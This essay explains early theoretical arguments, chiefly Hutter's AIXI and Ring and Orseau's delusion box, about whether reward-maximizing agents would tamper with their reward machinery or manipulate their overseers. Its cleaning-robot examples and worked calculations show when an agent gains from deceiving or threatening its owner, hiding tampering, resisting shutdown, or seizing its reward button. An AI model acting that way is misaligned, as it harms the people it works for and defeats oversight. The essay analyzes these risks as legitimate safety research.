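# Wireheading or manipulating overseers: what early arguments about reward-maximizing agents predicted

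## Where reward comes from and where an agent can interfere with it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program acts, receives a numerical reward that is higher when the people in charge like the result, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. People who work on AI safety have long worried that a program very good at this could get a high reward without doing the job. It could tamper with the equipment that delivers the reward, which researchers call wireheading. It could instead manipulate the people who decide the reward, for example by lying to them or frightening them. Arguments about which of these a reward-maximizing program would do go back to the early 2000s, and they are hard to follow without knowing how a reward gets from those people to the program.

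Suppose a cleaning robot's owner comes into the room every evening, looks around, and presses a button if the room is clean. The press sends a pulse down a wire, and the robot's memory records a 1. If the owner does not press the button, the memory records a 0.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a perception, which consists of an observation (for the robot, a camera image) and a numerical reward. The action may depend on everything the agent has done and perceived so far, and the agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards. A reward maximizer is an agent that chooses the actions it expects to yield the most total reward, regardless of what its designers meant the reward to represent.

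The environment is everything on the other side of this exchange, including people. Hutter deliberately included them because he expected that humans would eventually be the environment, and he wanted them to be able to dictate to the agent what is good and bad.

The agent's horizon is the number of future cycles whose rewards go into the sum. An agent that will run for *m* cycles has a horizon of *m* − *k* + 1 at cycle *k*. Designers who do not know *m* can instead discount later rewards by a factor γ per cycle, such as the probability that the agent survives the cycle. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is roughly 100 cycles.

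Hutter uses an example to show how much the horizon matters. An agent gets no reward for working, but after √*l* days of unbroken work it can take *l* days of holiday, each worth a reward of 1. If it has 110 days to live, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days of holiday, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would bring only about 73. With an infinite horizon, working longer before the holiday is always better, so the agent never stops working and gets no reward. The horizon likewise determines whether an agent should give up reward now for reward later, as when the robot moves a wardrobe to clean behind it or spends a week learning to reach the button.

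### AIXI's rule

The agent at the center of many of the early arguments is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward maximizer that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. No computer can evaluate its rule exactly, though researchers have built approximations that learned tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man by trial and error. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a slightly simplified version in one line:

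$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current cycle and *m* the last one. The formula reads most easily from the right:

- *q* is a computer program that might be the environment. *U*, a universal computer, runs *q* on the agent's actions and prints out observations and rewards. The sum takes in only those programs whose output matches everything the agent has perceived so far, together with the particular future under consideration.
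- 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is the weight of each program, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much, which is Occam's razor turned into arithmetic.
- The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life.
- The remaining sums average over what the agent might perceive, and the maxima pick the best action at each step. They alternate because the agent will choose tomorrow's action after seeing today's result.
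- The leftmost arg max returns the action that begins the best plan.

The agent receives reward only as *r*, a number in its input. No symbol represents a clean floor or an owner. The robot's history might fit a program in which the reward is 1 whenever the floor is clean. It might equally fit one in which the reward is 1 whenever the owner believes the floor is clean, or whenever current flows in a certain wire. If the robot has only ever cleaned honestly, these programs all produce the same record, but they predict different rewards for actions it has not tried.

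In the 2003 paper, Hutter modeled the agent and the environment as two machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The owner, the button and the wire all belong to the environment, so AIXI can affect them through its actions. But the model rules out interference with AIXI's own workings, whether by AIXI or by anyone else.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also places the computation of reward outside the agent. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that this computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This relies on what *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the secure feedback assumption, which is that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one.

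Nothing guarantees that a physical robot can't interfere with its own reward. Dario Amodei and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that even the score in a board game needs a sensor or a set of transistors to compute it, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with that hardware.

### From the room to the number

The reward channel is the whole path from a person's judgment to the number the agent receives. For the cleaning robot, it helps to start one step earlier, with what the owner sees.

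| Point on the path | What should happen | What interference looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's eyes | The owner sees the room as it is | The robot sweeps the dust under the sofa, or dims the lamp before the inspection |
| The owner's judgment | The owner decides freely, by their own standards | The robot threatens to smash the china, or slowly talks the owner out of minding dust |
| The button | Only the owner presses it | The robot presses it with its gripper, or tapes it down |
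| The wire | A pulse follows a press | The robot feeds in current from its own battery |
| The robot's memory | Each pulse becomes a 1 | The robot overwrites the stored number, or the program that writes it |

Cleaning the room also changes what the owner sees, of course. That is the job.

Where an agent can interfere depends on how the designers build the reward channel. The robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it can earn reward by closing its eyes. The robot with the owner and the button would gain nothing from that, because its reward doesn't pass through its camera. Many newer systems put a program between the person and the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes setups in which human feedback trains a program that then computes the reward. An agent could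 interfere with the feedback, the program or its output. One of the paper's hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that keeps the reward at its maximum.

Interference can also be brief or lasting. Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. If it pushes the block that the reward program repositions, the error lasts only until the program next writes a value. Pushing the other block, which serves as the zero point, corrupts every later reading. Similarly, the cleaning robot can press the button once for a reward of 1, or tape it down and receive 1 for every evening left in its horizon.

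### What an agent can do to people

The wire and the button can only work or fail to work. A robot can do several quite different things to its owner.

If the robot deceives the owner, the owner has a false belief about the room but applies the same standards and is still free not to press. A threatened owner knows the floor is filthy and presses anyway. An altered owner sees the dirt and presses gladly, without being threatened, because the robot has changed what they like. Kumar and colleagues describe a mild version of this, in which a personal assistant gets its user addicted to games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up without the assistant having to lie.

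Removing the owner does not bring reward by itself, because an absent owner cannot press the button. It brings reward only in combination with something else, such as a taped-down button that the owner would have untaped, or a more lenient person who takes over the inspections. Removal also matters if the owner can switch the agent off. Kumar and colleagues count interference with a supervisor's ability to halt the agent as a separate form of tampering. "Overseer" covers both the person who supplies the reward and the person who can stop the agent. Older texts use "teacher", "programmer", "operator" or "user".

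An agent that tampers with machinery may also deceive people. If the robot tapes the button down and hides the tape behind a curtain, it deceives its owner, but only to protect the tape, which produces the reward. But when the robot hides dust under the sofa, the deception itself gets the owner to press the button. An agent that would tamper with its reward would therefore not necessarily deceive people, because a lie is useful to it only if somebody could notice the tampering and undo it.

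### Rats, levers and the word "wireheading"

The idea of wireheading comes from 1950s psychology. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. The name came later, from Larry Niven's science fiction about people addicted to such currents.

*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's 1956 account of the discovery, which was an accident. An electrode had missed its target in one rat's brain. Whenever that rat went to corner A of a large box, the experimenter gave it a mild shock through the electrode, and it kept coming back to corner A. The next day the experimenters gave it a small shock for each step toward corner B, and it got there within five minutes. They could steer it to almost any spot in the box this way. Then they kept food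 from it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform, with mash at the end of both arms and a shock halfway down the right one. The rat went to the place where it got the shock, stopped there, and never reached the food.

The experimenters then let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn, and then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. In later work, rats with electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus pressed as often as 2,000 times an hour.

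Everitt and colleagues slightly exaggerate the story when they say the rats forgot to eat and sleep. In Olds's 1956 account, the rats slept readily once the current was off.

The change from button to lever seems more important than how often the rat pressed. While the experimenter held the button, the rat was in the same position as the cleaning robot, because its reward depended on a person's judgment of what it had done, and the person could use that to direct it. The lever let the rat reward itself without the person. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, sees a precise analogy between the lever and the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. But the experimenters built the lever and gave it to the rat. So the experiments are good evidence that an animal will choose a direct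 supply of reward over food when it has one, but they are no evidence about whether an agent would look for such a supply or build one.

Writers on AI have since used "wireheading" more and less broadly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses it narrowly. In its model, a principal (the owner, in the robot's case) observes the state of the world *s* and issues an inner reward *ř* = *u*\*(*s*), where *u*\* is the principal's true utility function. The agent receives *r* = *d<sub>s</sub>*(*ř*), where *d<sub>s</sub>* is the effect of the agent's tampering on the signal. Without tampering, *r* equals *ř*. Tape on the button makes *r* equal 1 regardless of *ř*. Since the principal sees *s* itself and judges it correctly, dust under the sofa has no obvious place in this model. It does fit the model of Kumar and colleagues, because their corruption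 function covers the user's state of mind and any bias in the information that reaches the user.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, also defines wireheading narrowly, as direct control of the reward signal, the sensors or both. In its example, a grid has one tile where the agent can alter its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10<sup>16</sup>. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) defines wireheading as manipulation of the measuring process. Under its formal test, an action is task-focused if it affects what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world. This works well if "the world" means the room, but if it includes the wire, splicing the wire also changes the state of the world and so counts as task-focused.

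In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues use "wireheading" broadly, for cases where an agent tampers with the physical implementation of its reward. They are particularly concerned about cases with a human in the loop, whom the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, starts with an AI that tricks a human tester into pressing its reward button, and at first calls this a clear case of wireheading. Armstrong then supposes that the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the developers want out of the way. The trick is now what the developers wanted, so it no longer counts as wireheading, even though the software and the behavior are the same.

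The broad usage is awkward for comparing predictions because it covers both an agent that tapes down its reward button and one that frightens its owner into giving reward. In the 2012 article, Hutter listed hacking the reward system and manipulating or threatening the teacher as separate open questions. Here, wireheading therefore means an agent's tampering with the signal or machinery that delivers its reward, so that the reward no longer depends on the task. Overseer manipulation means getting reward by deceiving, threatening or altering the people who give it, while the machinery works as its builders intended.

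Neither term covers every way of earning reward without doing the job. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans can tip out the bin and clean up again, without interfering with the reward channel. Researchers call the wider category reward hacking. A borderline case is a robot that takes hold of its owner's hand and uses it to push the reward button. The button and wire work properly, but the owner hasn't decided to give the reward. This is closer to wireheading because the robot is using the hand as part of the machinery.

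## Hutter (2003) on manipulating teachers and hacking the signal

Hutter's 2003 paper on AIXI has a short paragraph that deals with both wireheading and overseer manipulation. It comes near the end, among general remarks, and runs to five sentences without any mathematics. Hutter makes four claims in it:

1. An agent that is intelligent enough may get more reward by manipulating its human teachers psychologically, or by threatening them.
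2. Any intelligence superior to humans is able to do this, so the problem is not special to AIXI.
3. Without humans it can manipulate, AIXI may hack into its reward feedback directly.
4. AIXI will probably resist hacking, because hacking is unlikely to help it survive in the long term. Hutter compares this with most people's avoidance of hard drugs.

Hutter first presented AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The matching section of that report has miscellaneous remarks on game theory and on input and output, but nothing about robots, teachers or hacking. The 2003 paper keeps those remarks and adds new ones, including the paragraph on teachers and hacking, which appears under the heading "Mortal embodied agents". Hutter reprinted that paragraph almost word for word in a 2005 book.

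Most of the paper's examples are agents without bodies, such as predictors and gamblers. A robot also has to keep its hardware working, and Hutter expected it to do so because a malfunction would reduce its reward. But a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop before it has had time to learn about charging and receive zero reward from then on. Hutter concluded that designers must build in some survival skills from the start, as evolution did with animals' reflexes.

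### Manipulating and threatening teachers

Hutter predicted overseer manipulation in general, not deception in particular. His wording covers deceiving, threatening and altering people, and he didn't give an example or mention lying.

The prediction fits AIXI's rule well. If the programs that AIXI weighs most heavily predict that a frightened owner will press the button, then frightening the owner has a high expected reward.

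The paper's general model of agents can even describe the threat. Hutter pointed out that the agent and its environment are nearly symmetrical until one of them starts giving rewards, and that the environment could also interpret the agent's outputs as rewards. A threatened owner does roughly this, treating the robot's behavior as punishment and learning to press the button to make it stop. The agent then dictates what people do, which is the reverse of what Hutter wanted.

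His claim that this has nothing specifically to do with AIXI is only half right. The ability to manipulate people seems general, since anything much cleverer than its teachers could probably do it. But AIXI's motive comes from its design. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe that AIXI natively models only agents that maximize an external reward signal, and they extend it to other utility functions. An agent with some other goal might also manipulate people, perhaps to get money or to avoid being switched off, but showing this would take a separate argument that the 2003 paragraph doesn't contain.

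### What survival is worth to AIXI

Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist hacking depends on how much AIXI would lose by dying. If the robot stops working, it gets zero reward for every remaining cycle. Because AIXI's formula adds up only rewards, those missing rewards are the whole loss.

Two of Hutter's later remarks confirm this. In the 2012 article, he thought AIXI would likely commit suicide if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after death. In a later talk, condensed in the forum post *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he proposed giving an agent only negative rewards, so that it would prefer to stop functioning once it became superhuman. If death means zero reward, it is the best outcome available to such an agent.

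Hutter wrote in 2003 that hacking is unlikely to increase AIXI's long-term survival, but this isn't enough to show that AIXI would avoid it. If hacking raises the reward and leaves survival unchanged, AIXI should do it. AIXI would be deterred only if hacking shortened its life enough to cancel the gain in reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot has 1,000 evenings left and expects its owner to press the button on 900 of them. Taping the button down would bring a reward of 1,000, unless the tampering wrecks the robot at the outset. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected reward from taping is 1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 900 whenever *p* is below 10%. A worse cleaner that expects only 500 presses would accept a risk of up to 50%, so the worse a robot is at its job, the more it gains from tampering. If the robot can also give itself rewards far larger than 1, as in the AIXIjs demonstration,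 it would accept almost any risk.

Hutter may have had a more favorable case in mind, since he was writing about agents with no humans to manipulate, for example where the reward "serves a survival function". The 2012 article describes a hypothetical humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body. An agent that wanted to survive would leave its battery gauge alone, because it needs an accurate reading. AIXI maximizes the reward the gauge produces, so it would gain by making the gauge always read full. It would still have a reason to charge the battery, since the reward stops if the robot shuts down. It could do both as long as it had some other way to tell when the battery was low.

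### The drug comparison

Hard drugs can damage a person's body and judgment, and they often work less well with repeated use. Taping down a button, by contrast, leaves a robot's camera, motors and planning program working as before, and the robot receives a 1 every evening.

The comparison is even weaker for AIXI itself. Hutter's model puts AIXI's own workings out of reach, so no hack can impair its reasoning. The comparison has some force for a physical robot, which lacks this protection and might crash if it clumsily tried to overwrite its memory. But that only counts against clumsy methods, and a capable agent would look for a safer one.

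The horizon matters too. Suppose honest work brings a reward of *r* per cycle indefinitely, while hacking brings 1 per cycle for *n* cycles and then kills the agent. With a discount factor of γ per cycle, honest work is worth *r*/(1 − γ) and hacking is worth (1 − γ<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − γ). The agent therefore prefers to hack when

$$1-\gamma^{n} > r$$

If *r* is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the agent will accept a hack that kills it after 69 cycles. If γ is 0.999, it will accept only one that lets it live for at least 693. Hutter's comparison is therefore partly right, because a far-sighted agent turns down some fatal hacks that a short-sighted one would accept. But if the hack is harmless, *n* has no limit and the left side approaches 1. The agent then prefers hacking whenever honest work brings less than the maximum reward, however far-sighted it is.

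People also know what heroin does without trying it. A robot that dies in its first attempt at hacking, or the first time its battery runs flat, learns nothing from it. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world and in need of a teacher at first just to keep its battery charged. To resist a fatal hack, it would have to infer the danger from other evidence or be told about it.

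Finally, many people would refuse even a perfectly safe drug that kept them content for life, because they care about their children or their work, not only about how they feel. AIXI, by contrast, cleans floors only to get reward, and once the button is taped down, cleaning adds none.

### Why manipulation comes first

Hutter seems to have thought AIXI was more likely to manipulate humans than to hack its reward signal. He suggested that it may hack the signal when it has no humans to manipulate, but then doubted that it would. He expressed no such doubt about manipulation.

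But Hutter didn't argue for this ranking. He came closest when he remarked that every superior intelligence can manipulate humans. That remark is about ability, and an agent clever enough to manipulate its owner could presumably also learn to splice a wire.

Hutter could have argued that a robot that deals with its teachers every day gets plenty of practice at pleasing them, and may never find out where the reward wire runs. He could also have pointed out that teachers charge and repair the robot, so it has an interest in keeping them around.

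But manipulation is dangerous too. An owner who feels threatened may pull the plug, and so may one who catches the robot in a lie. Hutter considered the danger to survival only for hacking, and he did so in a case where it may be unusually small. If the robot has no humans around, nobody will notice the tape and switch it off. (His wording could also cover people who are present but can't be manipulated, and they would still be a threat to it.)

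The ranking depends on the circumstances. Suppose that taping the button has a 2% chance of ending the robot immediately, that threatening the owner has a 10% chance, and that the robot otherwise gets a reward of 1 on each of the 1,000 evenings. The expected reward is then 980 for taping and 900 for threatening, so AIXI tapes the button. If the risks were swapped, it would threaten the owner. Nothing in AIXI's rule makes it favor either people or wires, because it treats both as parts of the environment.

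### Hutter's statements from 2009 to 2012

Hutter continued to treat these as questions to investigate. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, he asked whether an advanced agent would like drugs, procreation, suicide and self-improvement, as The New Atlantis reported at the time.

Hutter took a question about wireheading in March 2010 at AGI-10, a conference on artificial general intelligence. According to someone who later described the video online, he said he could prove that wireheading won't happen in some cases, but not in all. The description doesn't identify the cases. The inequality above suggests how both claims could be true, since an agent will refuse a hack that kills it soon enough but has no reason to refuse a harmless one.

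In the 2012 article, Hutter briefly answers some of its open questions about AIXI. He answers "likely no" to whether AIXI would take drugs, by which he meant hacking the reward system, because death would make the long-term reward small. This argument is better than the one from 2003 because it is about reward, which AIXI does maximize, but it still assumes that hacking is deadly. Hutter also referred readers to Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, which, in Hibbard's summary, shows that reinforcement learning agents will choose to wirehead.

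Hutter left open whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher, and whether pure reward maximizers would be friendly, or would be egoists, psychopaths or killers. He thought many of the answers would depend on AIXI's upbringing. Upbringing could change what AIXI expects to happen if it threatens someone, but not what it maximizes.

### The dispute over what Hutter had conceded

Later in 2012, people argued about what Hutter had said in private. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a reply to criticism from Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He said that most would-be AI designers can't be persuaded that their designs are dangerous, but that Hutter was a rare exception. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter had realized after discussions with people from the institute that AIXI would kill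 its users and seize control of its reward button.

A reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this. Hutter answered: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

Yudkowsky stood by his account. He said that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions he had accepted, though he allowed that his own memory might be wrong. He also remembered Hutter responding to the worry by proposing a version of AIXI that discounts the future extremely steeply. This version would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it didn't expect a disturbance in the next five seconds. Carl Shulman, who had helped with Yudkowsky's reply, recalled overhearing a similar conversation, but it was between Yudkowsky and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, so it is little evidence of what Hutter had accepted.

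Yudkowsky's memory is plausible, because the steeply discounted agent would have been a sensible response to the worry. An agent that looks only seconds ahead gains nothing by killing its owner to protect years of future reward. But Hutter's publications fit his denial better, because only a few months earlier Hutter had called hacking unlikely and left the question about killers open.

### Hutter's later change of view

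By 2016, Hutter had moved away from the prediction that AIXI would resist wireheading. Everitt and Hutter wrote that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor, and concluded that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents. A danger can still outweigh that incentive, as with the 10% risk to the cleaning robot. But they treated wireheading as a problem for designers to solve, rather than something a clever agent would probably avoid by itself.

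*Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* reproduces a talk in which Hutter used the drug comparison to illustrate how agents may tamper with their reward or their observations, although in 2003 he had used it to illustrate why they wouldn't. According to the person who posted the transcript, Hutter cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably wirehead. He then invited students to prove or disprove the conjecture that the agent would go on preserving itself and acquiring resources even after wireheading.

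The poster guessed the opposite, that a perfect wirehead would change itself until its reward took almost no thought or resources, which would amount to suicide in a state of bliss. Hutter's conjecture fits AIXI's rule better. Even a supply of reward that needs very few resources can be cut off, and an agent that counts future rewards has a reason to prevent that before it stops thinking.

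## Ring and Orseau (2011) and the delusion box

Hutter supported his 2003 prediction with a comparison to hard drugs but no mathematics. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the question within AIXI's formalism. They gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite everything the agent perceives, and asked whether the agent would use it. They then asked what would change if the agent were mortal. They concluded that a reward maximizer would use the box in both cases, and that a mortal one would behave as if its only aim were to survive.

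### The inner environment and the box

Hutter modeled the environment as a single program, but Ring and Orseau split it into two parts. The inner environment contains the ordinary world, which for the cleaning robot means the room, the owner, the button and the wire. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and everything the agent perceives passes through it.

Mathematically, the box is a function *d* : *O* → *O*, where *O* is the set of possible observations. At step *t*, the inner environment sends an observation *o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>*, and the agent receives *o<sub>t</sub>* = *d<sub>t</sub>*(*o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>*). Rewards are part of the observation, so the box can change them too. At the start, *d* is the identity function, so the agent receives the inner environment's observations unchanged.

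The agent supplies the box's program. Each of its actions has two parts, *a<sub>t</sub>* = ⟨*d<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>*⟩, where *d<sub>t</sub>* is the program that the box will run at that step and *a<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>* is what the agent does in the inner environment. In a single action, the robot might drive to the window and program the box to leave the camera image alone and set the reward to 1. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions divide in this way, and has to learn it from experience.

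Ring and Orseau assumed that the inner environment cannot access the box's program. They did this for simplicity and to emphasize how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. On the cleaning robot's reward channel, the box comes after the wire and just before the memory. If the owner finds the floor dirty and refuses to press the button, the memory will still record a 1.

Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent any shortcut that gives an agent high utility in a way its designers didn't intend, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues later suggested experiments with delusion boxes, since they are easy to attach to any reinforcement learning environment. They thought it would be even more useful to build worlds where such shortcuts arise naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation in which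 an agent could alter the light waves around it.

### Four agents, one set of equations

AIXI adds up rewards. Ring and Orseau used a more general agent that adds up utility, so that the same equations would also cover agents with other aims. If *h* is a history (everything the agent has done and observed so far) and |*h*| is its length, the agent chooses its next action *a* by these rules:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

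$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\;\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The sum in both lines is the value of an action, averaged over the observations *o* that might follow it and weighted by their probability ρ. In the top line, *a*\* is the action with the highest value. In the bottom line, the value of a history is its utility *u*(*h*), multiplied by a weight *w* that depends on how far ahead the history lies, plus the value of the best action from there.

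The probabilities come from a prior weight ρ(*q*) on each program *q* that might be the environment, and ρ(*h*) is the total weight of the programs that fit the history *h*. If the weights are 2<sup>−|*q*|</sup> and the utility is the reward, the agent is AIXI. The arguments about the box work for any prior, as Hibbard (2011) pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions*.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in their utility *u* and horizon *w*. In the table, *t* is the current step, *k* is a future step and *m* is a constant.

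| Agent | Utility | Horizon | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | *w* = 1 if *k* − *t* ≤ *m*, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0; this can happen only once | *w* = 2<sup>*t*−*k*</sup>, so each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | Same as the reinforcement-learning agent | Yes |
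| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*) | *w* = 1 if *k* − *t* = *m*, otherwise 0 | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward. The other three agents receive no reward, so if they use the box too, the problem can't be specific to reward.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility looks odd at first. Every surprising observation rules out some candidate environments and so lowers ρ(*h*), the weight of those that remain. An agent that wants −ρ(*h*) to be as high as possible *m* steps from now will therefore try to rule out as many candidates as it can by then. (This utility runs from −1 to 0, although the general definition asks for a number from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to it would fix that without changing any of the agent's choices.)

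### When a reward maximizer uses the box

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step, and no other plan could earn more reward. The only complication is that the agent may not be sure a box exists.

Let *P* be the probability it assigns to there being a box. Let *r̄* be the average reward per step that it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compared the worst that could come of trying the box with the best that could come of leaving it alone, again per step:

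- If the agent tries the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't. The value is at least *P*.
- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets *r̄* when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't. The value is at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), which equals 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*).

The agent is bound to use the box once the lower limit on trying it exceeds the upper limit on leaving it alone:

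$$P > 1-P(1-\bar r)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

A robot whose owner never presses the button has *r̄* = 0, and it uses the box once it thinks the probability of a box is above 0.5, if not sooner. This threshold rises to 0.67 when *r̄* is 0.5 and to 0.91 when *r̄* is 0.9. At *r̄* = 1 the robot already gets all the reward the box could offer, so it has no reason to switch.

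These thresholds are upper limits, and the agent might well use the box at a lower probability. The derivation assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box, which favors honest work. If the robot instead expects 0.5 from cleaning whether or not a box exists, and nothing from reaching for a box that isn't there, it tries the box once *P* exceeds 0.5 rather than 0.67. If reaching for a missing box doesn't reduce its reward, any probability above zero is enough.

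*r̄* is the reward from the best plan that leaves the box alone, and that plan might be to frighten the owner into pressing the button rather than to do honest work. A robot that can get the button pressed on 90% of evenings by bullying its owner has the same *r̄*, and the same threshold of 0.91, as one that can do so by cleaning well. In this model, manipulating people and using the box are alternative ways to get reward, so the better manipulation works, the less an agent gains by switching to the box.

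Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only if it can prove the change is beneficial. Ring and Orseau noted that this design would not keep the agent away from the box, because using the box is beneficial by the agent's own measure.

### Would the agent find out about the box?

The derivation applies once *P* is high enough, and Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent has already explored enough to raise it that far. Hibbard restated this assumption as a claim that exploration can push *P* as close to 1 as needed. Exploration can do this, but an agent that maximizes reward doesn't necessarily explore that much.

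Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, also from 2011, mentions recent work showing that AIXI can settle into suboptimal behavior. *AIXIjs* includes a simple case. The programmer gave an approximate AIXI a prior on which the squares next to it were probably traps. A trap would lose it 5 points per step forever, while waiting in the corner lost it only 1 point per step. The grid had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run because its expected reward was always higher for waiting than for trying another square. A robot that started out nearly certain that interfering with its sensors is fatal could, for the same reason, never use a safe delusion box.

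The wireheading demonstration in *AIXIjs* supports the part of the argument about what an agent does once it knows how to alter its sensors. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, searched a grid for the ordinary source of reward until a tile that would alter its sensors came within six steps. It then stopped searching and went straight to the tile. From then on every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful again. Since it headed for the tile before it had ever stood on it, its model of the grid must already have included what the tile does. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence about whether an agent would discover how to alter its sensors for itself.

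Once the robot is certain of the box and has set its reward to 1, every action it could take in the room has the same value. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the action that comes first alphabetically, so the robot might sweep the floor forever or drive into a wall, depending on how its programmers named those actions.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent uses the box because it is quicker. Its goal depends only on its observations, so it can reach the goal by having the box print the right ones. Let |*o*<sup>+</sup>| be the length of the shortest series of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let *l* be the number of steps it would take to get there honestly. Since each step of delay halves the value, the box is worth at least *P* × 2<sup>−|*o*<sup>+</sup>|</sup> and honest work is worth at most 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The agent uses the box at the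 latest when

$$P>2^{\,|o^+|-l}$$

Suppose the robot's goal is to have seen four clean corners. The box can show it four pictures in four steps, while actually cleaning the corners takes ten. The threshold is then 2<sup>−6</sup>, so the robot uses the box even if it thinks there is only a 2% chance that one exists. This is far below the reward maximizer's thresholds because the goal-seeking agent discounts delay so steeply. If honest work took only five steps, the threshold would be 0.5. If the box saved no time, the agent would have no reason to use it under this argument.

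The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations more predictable. An ideal predictor makes about −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(*q*) mistakes in an environment *q* with prior weight ρ(*q*), because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the environments with a delusion box have a combined prior weight of about one in a thousand, the agent needs roughly ten mistakes to become convinced that it is in one of them. Identifying which one could take a thousand mistakes or more. The agent therefore learns that it has a box long before it can predict its surroundings, and it can then have the box show a blank wall and predict every observation correctly.

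The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it learns little from observations it has chosen itself. Suppose 16 candidate environments remain, each with a weight of 1/16, and eight of them contain a box. If the agent has the box print zeros, it may rule out the eight candidates without a box, which brings ρ(*h*) down to 1/2. Printing more zeros can't lower ρ(*h*) further, since the other eight candidates all predict them. If the agent observes its surroundings instead, three well-chosen yes-or-no observations could cut those eight candidates to one and bring ρ(*h*) down to 1/16.

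This argument depends on the box being unable to produce randomness. Hibbard writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations if it can't predict the environment and the box's programs can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that tossed coins would be very attractive to the agent, because each toss halves ρ(*h*). The agent would count the results as knowledge about its environment, although they wouldn't help it predict anything else.

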